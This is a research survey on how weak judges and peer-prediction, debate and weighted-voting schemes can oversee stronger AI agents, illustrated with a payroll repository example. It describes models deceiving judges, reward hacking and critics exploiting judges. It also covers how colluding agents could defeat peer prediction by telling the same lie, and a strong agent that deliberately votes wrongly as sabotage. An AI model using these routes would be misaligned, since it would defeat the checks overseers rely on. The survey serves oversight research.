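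Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the debate method in 2018, in *AI safety via debate*. They proved that, if both debaters play perfectly, a judge limited to quick calculations can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who hears only one side can settle only questions in NP, whose answers are quick to check once someone supplies the right evidence. Debate can do more because each objection narrows the dispute, until the judge only has to check one step. The proof assumes that an honest debater can always find the flaw in a false argument, which real models may fail to do.

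Tests with language models in 2024 gave mixed results. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al.) found that debate helped weaker judges when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* found that when judges could see everything the debaters saw, debate had no consistent advantage over letting the judges answer alone. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from debaters quoting the hidden text. *The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises the 2024 evidence as showing that weak judges can oversee strong models in some conditions but fail when the capability gap becomes too large.

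More recent work suggests that the size of the capability gap is not the best predictor. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model proposed a solution to a coding or logic problem, and the same model, in a separate role, acted as a critic who could agree or disagree. A weaker judge then decided whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

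Each judge's score is its macro-F1, which averages how well it identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones. A judge that approves everything therefore scores badly, even if most solutions are correct.

| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Problems solved alone (stronger model / judge) | Change in judge's score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% / 65.2% | +14.0 points |
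| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% / 59.0% | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% / 52.0% | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% / 12.5% | +14.0 points |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 60.5% / 28.8% | +15.7 points |

Debate helped in the two pairings with the widest gaps in capability. Gemini 3 Flash solved only one logic puzzle in eight by itself, yet a critic made it a much better judge of Gemini 3.1 Pro's solutions. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairings where debate didn't help, the critic was about as good as the judge at telling them apart. The judges also did far less checking of their own once a critic had spoken, and tended to summarise its opinion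 instead.

These conditions are a plausible hypothesis but not yet an established rule, because they rest on only five pairings and the logic puzzles were much harder than the coding problems. An organisation could still test for them before relying on a weak reviewer, by measuring whether the critic outperforms the reviewer and whether the reviewer checks the critic's claims.

Where debate worked, the share of wrong solutions that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of right solutions they rejected stayed about the same. A single critique produced nearly all of this improvement, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. A second copy of the same model can evidently catch some of the first copy's mistakes when its job is to evaluate the first copy's work, although the two may still share other mistakes.

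Developers can also use debate while training a model. A model that trains on a weaker judge's verdicts tends to learn which wrong answers the judge will accept, a problem known as reward hacking. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. Without a critic, the judge's approval rose while the share of correct answers fell. When they added a critic and trained it alongside the model, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer.

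Debate raised peak accuracy only from 72.6% to 74.7%, about 45% of the gain from training against an answer key, which reached 77.3%. Accuracy also stayed near its peak, which is more useful than the gain itself because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training. A weaker judge failed sooner, but letting the first model reply to the critic compensated for this.

Debate also went wrong in early runs, when the critic learned to exploit a weakness in the judge and won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues prevented this by limiting critiques to 150 words, which also excluded objections that take longer to explain. The model started slightly below its judge on these problems and overtook it during training, so the experiment covers only a moderate capability gap.

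### Judges with beliefs of their own

A judge that already has an opinion may listen to a debate mainly for arguments that support it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this by recording judges' answers before and after they saw two copies of Opus 4.5 debate questions about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments. Each question had two possible answers. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When people instead questioned a single copy that argued for one answer, their accuracy did not improve.

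Results for weaker AI judges were less consistent. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, slightly worse than guessing. Several of the stronger judges had little room to improve because they already answered most questions correctly, but this doesn't explain why the smallest models got worse.

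Carro and colleagues also wrote a true or false general belief about each topic into the AI judges' instructions. Debate pushed Sonnet 4 further towards the belief it had been given, lowering its accuracy from 13.1% to 8.1% when the belief was false and raising it from 91.4% to 93.4% when the belief was true. With a false belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2% after debate, though it was still wrong in most cases. A belief written into a prompt may be harder to change than one a model holds by itself, so these figures could exaggerate the problem.

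People are vulnerable too, especially when they know that the system they are judging is usually right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, asked 192 people difficult questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants could question a GPT-3.5 model that had correctly answered exactly three of each person's four questions when the researchers tested it beforehand. After talking to it, people were right 71% of the time, up from about 55% alone but below the 75% they would have scored by accepting all its original answers.

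Showing people the model's arguments for both answers made no difference to their overall accuracy, but it helped when the model was wrong. In a second study with GPT-4, people became more confident in its answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment with more optimistic results. They concluded that people had probably done well partly because they knew things the model did not, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

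Presentation can also sway a judge. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) showed 369 people AI debates about detective stories and shifted their verdicts by 8.6 percentage points through the style of argument alone, whichever side was right. Debaters may also be more persuasive when they believe what they are arguing, as *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports from tests on subjective questions. If this holds for factual questions too, debate would work less well when a strong model is sincerely mistaken, because the copy assigned to the correct answer would argue for it less convincingly.

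A judge's confidence may help to decide which verdicts to trust. In Carro and colleagues' experiments with human judges, people were right 61% of the time after a debate, but those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74% of the time. A group could send the less confident verdicts to another reviewer. These human results don't show whether the confidence of weak AI judges is as informative.

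### Noticing a source that lies

Agents in a group also rely on each other's reports about things they have not seen. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test of whether agents notice when one source is lying. An agent had to make ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, and its only information came from four scouts. Each scout reported on part of the situation, and the parts overlapped. One scout lied at a fixed rate about facts that affected the decisions. Nobody warned the agent that any scout might be unreliable.

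The overlap made the lies detectable, because a false report would eventually contradict an honest one. As the scout lied more often, the listener's routing accuracy fell to 0.62 for the Sonnet models but stayed near 0.85 for Mythos 5. Newer models generally did better across the scenarios Anthropic tried. All the listeners were Claude models.

The task varied the ability of the listeners but not of the scouts, who followed scripts. A capable liar would presumably be harder to catch. But the task shows how a group can make up for some lack of ability. The listener did not need to be able to inspect the routes, because it could compare overlapping reports from mostly honest sources. In the repository, weak agents that each see part of the strong agent's activity might likewise expose a false report about that activity without understanding the tax code.

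Making agents more suspicious of everyone would make them more likely to dismiss a lone dissenter who is right. Anthropic also found that groups often fail to act on a decisive fact that only one member knows, so agents need to distrust liars without ignoring such a member.

### Persuasion and bargaining

A judge who hears from only one strong agent is in a weaker position than one who hears a debate. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that judges agreed more often with a stronger adviser, which made them less accurate when the experimenters assigned the adviser a wrong answer half the time. Carro and colleagues saw the same problem with newer models, where Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 84.4% to 76.6% after it talked to Opus 4.5 as its only adviser, a statistically significant drop. A reviewer in the repository could be influenced in the same way if it asks the strong agent to explain its own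 code.

Bargaining gives another measure of a capability gap's effect, because the stronger agent's advantage shows up in the price. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) studied buyers and sellers in simulated supply chains. When GPT-5.2 bargained with the weaker GPT-5-mini, it took the larger share of the deal's value whether it bought or sold, mainly because it held out for more rounds. The total value of the deals barely fell. An overseer that checked only whether the deals were efficient would therefore miss that the weaker agent was consistently losing out.

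Bargaining strength appears to depend on the role and on a model's habits as well as on its general ability. The same study found that capability rank did not determine which model came out ahead when the models came from different companies. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), the small model GPT-4.1-nano often captured the entire surplus as a seller, meaning all the value the two sides could have shared. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found that larger models generally got better prices, but that the choice of model mattered more for the seller than for the buyer.

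The clearest evidence on whether the losing side notices its disadvantage comes from a real market. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings for a week, with a budget of $100 each. Anthropic's *Project Deal* reports 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In a parallel experiment that Anthropic kept secret from the participants, some people had Opus 4.5 as their agent and others had the smaller Haiku 4.5. The people with Opus got objectively better outcomes, but according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*, those with Haiku did not realise they were losing out. Anthropic surveyed the people but not their agents, so we don't know whether Haiku could have detected its own disadvantage.

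One possible remedy is to give the weaker side an adviser. In *LLM Wardens* (2026), a third model, the warden, watches a conversation between a target and a potentially misaligned model and can privately warn the target after each turn. The warden cannot see the potentially misaligned model's private reasoning or block its messages, so the target still has to decide whether to believe the warning.

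## Scoring agents by how well their answers predict one another

Peer prediction scores an agent's answer by how much it helps to predict other agents' answers to the same question. Nobody has to know the correct answer, or decide which side is right as a debate judge must, so a weak overseer could in principle score agents far more capable than itself.

### Surveys without an answer key

The method comes from mechanism design, a branch of economics that looks for rules under which self-interested people do best by behaving as the designer wants. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser described it in 2005. They paid each person according to how well that person's report predicted somebody else's. To calculate the payments, the organiser had to know the respondents' shared prior, meaning their beliefs about how likely each report was before anyone had reported.

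Drazen Prelec had published a way around this requirement in 2004. His Bayesian Truth Serum asks each respondent for an answer and a prediction of how the others will answer. An answer scores higher if it is more common than the respondents predicted, and a prediction scores higher the closer it is to the actual distribution of answers.

*Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the principle with a survey on whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Suppose 80% of respondents wrongly say yes and expect 95% of people to agree with them. The other 20% know that the capital is Harrisburg, but they expect 80% of people to get it wrong and say yes. On average, respondents predict that 8% will say no. Because 20% actually do, "no" is the surprisingly common answer, even though it loses the vote. This works because only the respondents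 who know the right answer can anticipate the mistake.

### Source, target and expert

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) adapts peer prediction to language models. In slides about the work, Qiu and colleagues start with a simple rule that ranks Alice above Bob if she can predict his answer but he can't predict hers. Alice could cheat by predicting Bob honestly and giving a random answer of her own, which nobody can predict. Their method therefore asks Alice and Bob only for answers and has a third party make the predictions.

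The agents under evaluation are called participants. The third party, called the expert, is a separate model that may be much weaker than they are. Once every participant has answered a question, the algorithm goes through these steps:

1. Take one participant's answer as the source and another's as the target.
2. Find the probability that the expert gives to the target's answer before it sees the source's answer.
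3. Show the expert the source's answer and find the probability again.
4. Add the difference between the two logarithms to the source's score.

The contribution to the source's score is

log Pr(target's answer | source's answer) − log Pr(target's answer)

The algorithm repeats this for every pair of participants and every expert, which takes about n²m rounds per question for n participants and m experts. Participants do not know when they are the source, so they have reason to answer well every time. Experts also get a score, which is highest on average when they report their true probabilities. Developers could use this score to train experts they do not trust, although Qiu and colleagues did not need to.

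Suppose two strong agents in the payroll repository separately explain how the new tax module treats employees who join mid-year. The expert is a small model that cannot follow the code. Before it sees the first agent's explanation, it gives the second agent's explanation a probability of 0.2. The first agent's score then depends on how it answered:

| First agent's answer | New probability of the second agent's answer | Score (natural logarithm) |
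|---|---|---|
| Honest and detailed | 0.5 | log(0.5/0.2) ≈ 0.92 |
| Vague | 0.22 | log(0.22/0.2) ≈ 0.10 |
| False | 0.1 | log(0.1/0.2) ≈ −0.69 |

A vague answer earns little even if it is true, so the score gives agents a reason to be informative as well as honest.

Real explanations run to hundreds of words, so the probability of any exact wording is tiny, but only the ratio between the two probabilities matters. The expert does not have to state them, because a language model implicitly assigns a probability to any text. Qiu and colleagues give the expert the target's actual answer and read off the probability it assigns. The prompt also includes three earlier questions with both participants' answers, from which the expert can infer how each tends to respond.

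### Why honesty should pay

Suppose two agents answer yes-or-no questions on which both answers are equally likely, and each agent is independently right 80% of the time. They agree on 68% of the questions (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). An expert that knows this will raise its probability for the answer the source gave from 0.5 to 0.68. If both agents are honest, the source's average score is

0.68 × log(0.68/0.5) + 0.32 × log(0.32/0.5) ≈ 0.07

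The source's average score falls to −0.07 if it answers at random while the expert still assumes it is honest, and to −0.21 if it always states the opposite of what it believes.

When agents answer honestly, their average score is the mutual information between the two agents' answers, a measure of how much one reveals about the other. An agent cannot increase this by rewriting its answer unless it has further information about what the other agent will say. Qiu and colleagues use this to prove their first theorem, which states that if all participants and experts share the same prior, honest reporting by everybody is an equilibrium, meaning that no agent can expect to gain by being the only one to lie. No other equilibrium gives any agent a higher expected score. The algorithm does not require the prior as an input.

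Models with different training data will not share a prior exactly. The second theorem allows for differences, provided that the priors of participants and experts are independent draws from the same population and do not differ without limit. With enough participants and experts, an agent that lies alone can then expect to gain at most a small amount ε. This holds with probability 1 − δ if the numbers of participants (n) and experts (m) are both at least

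(16(I₀ + L₀)/ε) × log((I₀ + L₀)/ε + |A|/δ)

I₀ limits how strongly one participant's answer can change the probability of another's. L₀ limits how far agents can disagree about the probability of an answer, and |A| is the number of possible answers. For a question with four options, taking I₀ + L₀ = 2, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 gives about 1,500 participants and the same number of experts. A version mentioned in the proof has ε² in place of ε, which would make both numbers more than ten times larger. The experiments typically used four participants, so this guarantee does little to explain their success.

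Both theorems concern an agent's incentive to lie while the others are honest. They do not guarantee that a liar will score below the honest agents. By Bayes's rule, two answers raise each other's log probability by the same amount. If an expert's probabilities obey this rule, two participants compared only with each other must get equal scores, and a lie by one lowers both. Qiu and colleagues report that the method often identifies the liar even in groups of two, which must be due to some behavior of real experts that the theorems leave out. In a larger group, an honest agent can also score well by predicting the other honest agents' answers.

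### Retraining a deceptive model

Qiu and colleagues tested the score as a training signal on about 37,000 questions from 85 domains, including mathematics, medicine and law. They first trained Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. The participants were four copies of the original model, one of them instructed to deceive. The expert was SmolLM-135M, which has only 135 million parameters. They used the scores to build 120,000 pairs of a high-scoring and a low-scoring answer, then trained the deceptive model to prefer the high-scoring ones. They used the correct answers only to measure the results.

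This recovered most of the lost accuracy. Qiu and colleagues also tried training on the ratings of an ordinary judge, a model that reads each answer and marks it, but that worked less well, even with a 7B judge about fifty times larger than the expert. The result is impressive for so small an expert. However, three of the four participants were honest copies of the model the researchers wanted to restore, so the group already had most of the truthful behaviour that the training had to bring back.

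Another set of experiments measured how well scores separated honest answers from deceptive ones. In each run, all the participants were copies of one model, with 2B, 8B or 27B parameters. They differed only in their instructions, which asked for either honest answers or false but very convincing ones. Experts and judges ranged from 0.135B to 7B. Ordinary judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, presumably because they scored the convincing lies higher than the truth. Peer prediction still worked when the participants were over 100 times larger than the expert. Its scores separated honest from deceptive answers better as the number of participants grew, and groups of experts tended to beat their best single member.

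To test whether the score simply rewards whatever resembles the majority, Qiu and colleagues ran groups with equal numbers of honest and deceptive participants from three model families. The results followed the same trend. The trend also held with MisleadLM, which other researchers had trained on human feedback and which had learned to mislead people without being told to. All the models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier.

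In the deception experiments, the expert and the participants differed in capability, but the participants were about as capable as one another. Qiu and colleagues also scored 8B, 70B and 405B models together and found that larger models generally scored higher, but none of these models was told to deceive. The experiments therefore did not test a strong liar among weaker honest agents, which is the case that matters most for a mixed group.

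### How far a wider gap helps

Qiu and colleagues explain the surprising effect of size by comparing the expert to a juror, the target to a defendant and the source to an informant. A capable juror can work out most of what the defendant will say and gains little from the informant, but a weak juror has to rely on the informant, who can help a lot by being honest or do a lot of damage by being dishonest.

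In the payroll example, the scores for the honest and false answers were 1.61 points apart. Suppose a stronger expert starts at 0.8, moves to 0.85 after the honest answer and drops to 0.75 after the false one. The scores are then only 0.13 points apart, a difference that random variation could easily hide.

This explanation also implies a lower limit. An expert too weak to understand the source's answer would not change its prediction at all, and every answer would score zero. The best expert should therefore be weak, but not as weak as possible. Qiu and colleagues' own comparison with correct answers fits this. They scored participants of between 0.5B and 8B and calculated the correlation between each score and whether the answer was right:

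| Size of expert or judge | 0.135B | 0.36B | 0.5B | 1B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer prediction | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.05 | −0.04 | −0.16 |
| Ordinary judge | 0.04 | −0.01 | −0.02 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.24 |

Even a good score tends to correlate weakly with a right-or-wrong outcome, so comparing the rows is more informative than looking at the size of the numbers. Peer prediction did best with a 0.5B expert, where it performed about as well as an ordinary 3B judge. With a 7B expert, wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones. The juror comparison can explain a correlation that falls towards zero, but not one that becomes negative.

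Results for individual model pairings are even less consistent. When two copies of Qwen2.5-7B answered, one honestly and one deceptively, a 0.5B expert gave the honest copy the higher score on 80% of questions. A 3B expert did so on 44%, and a 7B expert, the same size as the participants, on 74%. The pattern depends on the particular models as well as on the gap between them, so a weaker expert is not always better. Qiu and colleagues recommend testing several experts on a small set of tasks with known answers. If a trustworthy judge about as strong as the participants is available, their figures suggest using that judge instead.

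How closely scores track accuracy also depends on the subject. The correlation between average scores and average accuracy was 0.80 across mathematical subjects, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, where higher scores went with lower accuracy. In the repository, this method is therefore better suited to a calculation about tax withholding than to a question about which of two designs users will prefer.

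Nobody seems to have repeated the experiments with gaps of over 100 times. The nearest independent evidence is in *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which compared ordinary judges with several scores based on mutual information. It took reviews, summaries and answers from seven datasets and rewrote them in ways that added no information, for example by appending filler sentences or making every claim more extreme. The judges agreed best with human ratings of the original texts, but the rewriting could raise the marks they gave. The scores based on mutual information were much harder to raise this way. However, they are estimates, and agents may be able to exploit their errors. *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (2025) found that changes as simple as switching upper and lower case made such scores worse at telling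 faithful agents from problematic ones, although one of the scores held up better than the judges did.

### When agents agree on something false

The two agents in the yes-or-no example scored 0.07 on average when they made their mistakes independently. Suppose they are instead copies that always give the same answer. The source's answer then fully predicts the target's, and the average score rises to log 2, or 0.69, even though the agents are still right only 80% of the time. Peer prediction rewards shared errors as much as shared knowledge.

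Language models do share many errors. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues asked five open models yes-or-no questions, collected 25 answers to each question from each model, and combined them in five ways. One was the Surprisingly Popular rule, which picks the answer that is more common than predicted, as in the Philadelphia example. None of the five reliably beat a single answer from one model. The models were better at predicting what other models would say than at telling whether those answers were true. On a set of 35 expert-level questions, choosing the opposite of the surprisingly popular answer would have been right 80% of the time. Because the set is so small and the models did far worse than chance on it, this result is weak evidence of how often the same thing would happen elsewhere. The researchers also did not test Qiu and colleagues' method, which scores whole explanations and could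 pick up differences that a yes-or-no answer hides.

*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) is more encouraging. It found that agreement between different models was a good way to choose among candidate solutions to reasoning problems, and attributed this to the models making different mistakes. Peer prediction should likewise be safest among participants with different training. But different agents can still draw on the same source. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, examine this problem in crowd workers who let a language model answer for them. If two workers copy from the same model, their answers will predict each other very well.

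### Agreeing to lie

If both agents in the yes-or-no example always state the opposite of what they believe, they still agree on 68% of questions. An expert that knows about the reversal gives them the same score of 0.07 that honest agents receive, because the score depends only on how much the answers reveal about each other, and reversing every answer doesn't change that. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) makes the same exception in its proof that honesty is the best strategy, since consistently relabelled answers score as well as truthful ones.

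Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, argue that training is unlikely to reach this reversal. A model usually starts out close to honest, so to reach full reversal it would have to pass through a mixture of honest and reversed answers, which is less informative and so gets less reward. This does not protect a model that starts out deceptive.

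One study used Prelec's Bayesian Truth Serum to train models against sycophancy, the tendency to give the answer a user appears to want. It treated 64 answers sampled from one model as the "respondents". With the 3B model SmolLM3, the share of answers that changed when the user stated an opinion fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy under this pressure rose from 80% to 93%. The training used no labelled correct answers, but it took about 80 times as much computation as training on labelled examples. Of four other models, three barely changed and one improved, though the researchers had to choose its final version by hand.

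In two of Mytsyk and colleagues' training runs, the model collapsed into giving the same answer to everything. The Truth Serum gives no reward when all respondents give the same answer and confidently predict that the others will too, so training has no signal to correct the collapse. Stronger theoretical guarantees also did not reliably produce better results. A variant of the Truth Serum with a stronger guarantee for small groups did not significantly reduce sycophancy, while a simpler method with a weaker guarantee worked about as well as the original. All of these methods reward a model for reporting what it believes, so they cannot correct a wrong belief.

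Agents may also lie without agreeing on a code. Qiu and colleagues varied the number of deceptive copies in a group of four. With a 7B expert, the deceptive copies scored higher than the honest ones once they made up half the group. With a 0.36B expert, honest copies still scored higher in an evenly divided group, and the results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive. Even then, a copy would on average have raised its score by switching to honesty if the others didn't change. However, each deceptive copy made up its own lies. If all three had told the same lie, each one's answer would have helped to predict the other two, and the honest agent's answer would have been the outlier.

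### Knowledge that only one agent has

Under peer prediction, an agent cannot raise its score by reporting something that has no bearing on what any other agent will say, as Qiu and colleagues point out in their slides. This weakness is especially serious in unequal groups. Qiu and colleagues suggest making the group large and varied, so that an agent can never be sure it is the only one that knows something. They describe this remedy, and a similar one for collusion, as more of a heuristic than a robust solution.

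In the repository, suppose only the strong agent understands that the tax module overcharges people who join mid-year. The weaker agents all say the module works, because the tests pass. If the strong agent says the same, the expert can predict the weaker agents' answers more easily. If it reports the error, the expert may become less sure of what they will say, and the strong agent then loses points even though its answer is correct. It could try to recover the points by explaining why the others will miss the error, but an agent that cares about its score could more easily keep quiet. *Surprising Popularity*, an essay on the blog Overcoming Bias, makes a similar criticism of Prelec's approach. It predicts that such mechanisms will produce the standard answer on which experts coordinate, and argues that people looking for an unpopular truth need something closer to a prediction market.

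A second strong agent would fix much of this, since each strong agent could then earn points by reporting what the other also knows. Peer prediction can work when the expert is far weaker than the participants, but it is much less useful when one participant is far more capable than the rest.

### From answers to long tasks

These experiments used only answers to self-contained questions that several models had attempted separately. An agent at work may run hundreds of commands, and two agents with the same assignment will rarely take the same steps. One agent's log might therefore be of little use for predicting the other's, even if both did honest work. Organisations also seldom pay for several agents to do a whole job independently, and agents that share a repository can read one another's changes before anyone questions them.

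Agents that work together for a long time may also stop checking each other's claims. *PROVE* (2026) studies multi-step games in which agents should ask for evidence before they accept a peer's claim. If the peer is right more than half the time, accepting claims without evidence earns the most reward, so agents that learn from feedback gradually stop asking for it. Of 100 agents built on Qwen3.6, 98 wrote a note relaxing the requirement to ask for evidence before they first broke it. Once agents repeat each other's claims without checking them, their answers predict each other well whether or not the claims are true.

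Scoring answers about the work may be more practical than scoring the work itself. After the strong agent submits its tax module, the software that runs the group could ask every agent, separately and without warning, how much the module withholds from an employee who starts in July. This needs only short answers and gives the agents little opportunity to coordinate. An agent that wanted to hide something would still have an advantage if it could guess the questions, and the check depends on someone thinking to ask about a July start.

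## Combining the votes of unequal agents

A group of agents may know which members usually give good answers, but it still has to combine their opinions into one verdict. If no agent has the authority to decide, the group usually votes, and it must choose how much each vote counts. Equal votes spread power evenly, but they let several weak agents overrule a strong one that is right. Giving the strong agent's vote more weight makes the group more accurate if that agent is honest, but it also leaves the group more vulnerable to a dishonest one.

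Suppose a fourth weak agent joins the payroll repository, and the five agents must approve or reject changes from an outside contributor. Half of the changes are safe. The strong agent judges 95% of changes correctly and each weak agent 70%, and these rates are the same for safe and unsafe changes. Suppose also that the agents make mistakes independently, which is optimistic for agents built on similar models.

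### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, worked out in 1785 how accurate a majority vote is. If an odd number N of voters each have the same probability p of being right, and they err independently, the majority is right with probability

P(N) = Σ C(N, h) × p^h × (1 − p)^(N − h), summed over h from (N + 1)/2 to N

where C(N, h) is the number of ways to pick h voters out of N. If p is above one half, this probability rises towards 1 as the group grows. If p is below one half, it falls towards 0. One weak agent is right 70% of the time, a majority of three weak agents 78.4%, and a majority of five 83.7%. It takes fifteen of them to match the strong agent's 95%.

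The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) rejects the idea that very large groups become infallible, because voters usually share evidence and a bigger group cannot correct evidence that misleads everyone. It treats unequal ability as the main threat to the more modest claim that larger groups are more accurate than smaller ones. In the repository, the strong agent alone is right 95% of the time. If two weak agents join it and all three votes count equally, accuracy drops to 88.9%, because the weak agents can outvote the strong one when it is right.

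With all four weak agents, there are two ways for the majority to be right. If the strong agent is right, at least two of the weak agents must agree with it. The chance that none of them is right is 0.3⁴, or 0.0081, and the chance that exactly one is right is 4 × 0.7 × 0.3³, or 0.0756, which leaves 0.9163 for two or more. If the strong agent is wrong, at least three weak agents must be right, which has a probability of 4 × 0.7³ × 0.3 + 0.7⁴, or 0.6517. The group's accuracy is therefore

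0.95 × 0.9163 + 0.05 × 0.6517 ≈ 0.903

When all votes count equally, the five agents together do almost five points worse than the strong agent alone. The group would need twelve weak members to outperform the strong agent.

### The optimal weights

Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, looked for the best rule for people who share a goal but differ in their ability to see how to reach it, such as the three department heads who manage a firm. The answer is a weighted vote. If the voters err independently and both options are equally likely to be right beforehand, each voter's weight should be

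w = log(p / (1 − p))

The weights come from comparing how likely a pattern of votes is under each answer. Suppose the strong agent calls a change safe and all four weak agents call it unsafe. If the change is safe, the probability of this pattern is 0.95 × 0.3⁴, or 0.0077. If it is unsafe, the probability is 0.05 × 0.7⁴, or 0.0120. The change is more likely to be unsafe, with a probability of about 61%, so the group should side with the weak agents. In general, each vote multiplies the odds on the answer it supports by p/(1 − p). Taking logarithms turns this into addition, so the group can add up the weights on each side. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) gives the same derivation for groups of language models.

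The strong agent's weight is log(0.95/0.05), or 2.94 in natural logarithms, and each weak agent's is log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. One strong vote is worth about three and a half weak ones. The four weak agents have a combined weight of 3.39, so they can overrule the strong agent, but only if they are unanimous. The group is right if the strong agent is right and at least one weak agent supports it, or if the strong agent is wrong and all four weak agents are right:

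0.95 × (1 − 0.0081) + 0.05 × 0.2401 ≈ 0.954

This beats the strong agent's own accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The original repository had only three weak agents, whose combined weight would be 2.54. They could never overrule the strong agent, so the best rule would be to follow its vote.

In *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, Shapley and Grofman (1984) point out that the formula gives an agent the same weight in any group, although its power depends on the other members. The strong agent's weight is 2.94 in both versions of the repository, but it is a dictator in only one of them. A voter's power can also change when another voter improves. In one of their examples, three voters are right 55%, 60% and 70% of the time, and the best rule is to follow the third. If the first voter improves to 65%, the best rule becomes a simple majority.

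The weights also explain why the first two weak agents did harm when all votes counted equally. Ben-Yashar and Nitzan show in *Are Two Better than One?* that adding two members is sure to help if their combined weight exceeds that of any existing member. The two weak agents have a combined weight of only 1.69, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the strong agent's vote, but under majority rule they outvote it.

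Weak agents can outvote a strong one more easily when a question has more than two possible answers. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, derive the optimal weight for K options as log((K − 1)p/(1 − p)). With four options, the strong agent's weight becomes 4.04 and each weak agent's 1.95, so three weak agents that agree on an answer can overrule it. Their agreement is better evidence than it would be on a yes-or-no question because independent mistakes would usually be spread across the three wrong answers. Real models often choose the same plausible wrong answer, and the formula then gives their agreement too much weight.

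### When the strong agent votes wrongly on purpose

Now suppose the strong agent secretly wants to let unsafe changes into the program and keep safe ones out, so it always votes for the wrong answer. Under equal votes, the group is right whenever at least three of the four weak agents are, which happens 65.2% of the time. Under the optimal weights, the group is right only when all four weak agents are, so its accuracy falls to 0.7⁴, or 24.0%.

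| Group and rule | Strong agent honest | Strong agent always votes wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Strong agent decides alone | 95.0% | 0% |
| Four weak agents, equal votes | 90.3% | 65.2% |
| Four weak agents, optimal weights | 95.4% | 24.0% |
| Eight weak agents, equal votes | 93.5% | 80.6% |
| Eight weak agents, optimal weights | 96.7% | 55.2% |

With four weak agents, weighting the votes raises accuracy by about 5 percentage points if the strong agent is honest and lowers it by about 41 if it is not. Equal votes are therefore better if the probability of sabotage is above roughly 11%, assuming a sabotaged decision does no more harm than an honest mistake. If it does ten times as much harm, the threshold drops to about 1.2%. Few organisations could be confident that the probability of sabotage by their strongest agent is below that.

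Adding weak agents reduces the conflict between accuracy and resistance to sabotage. With eight, the optimal rule is more accurate and much harder to sabotage than with four. Adding a second strong agent helps even more. In another of Shapley and Grofman's examples, two voters are right 90% of the time and three are right 60% of the time. A simple majority is right 87.7% of the time. The optimal weights raise accuracy to 92.7% by letting the two strong voters decide when they agree and the other three break the tie when they don't. If one strong voter always votes wrongly, the weighted group is right 58.3% of the time and a simple majority is right 60.5% of the time. The weights lower accuracy by only about two points under sabotage because the honest strong voter cancels out the dishonest one.

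Equal votes protect the group only if the weak agents vote on their own judgement. If each weak agent knows everyone's accuracy and hears the strong agent's verdict before voting, one that disagrees should conclude that it is probably mistaken, since its own weight is 0.85 and the strong agent's is 2.94. If all four reason like this, they always vote with the strong agent. The group is then right 95% of the time with an honest strong agent and never with a dishonest one, as if the strong agent had decided alone. A group that wants the protection of equal votes should collect them before any discussion and keep them secret until everyone has voted.

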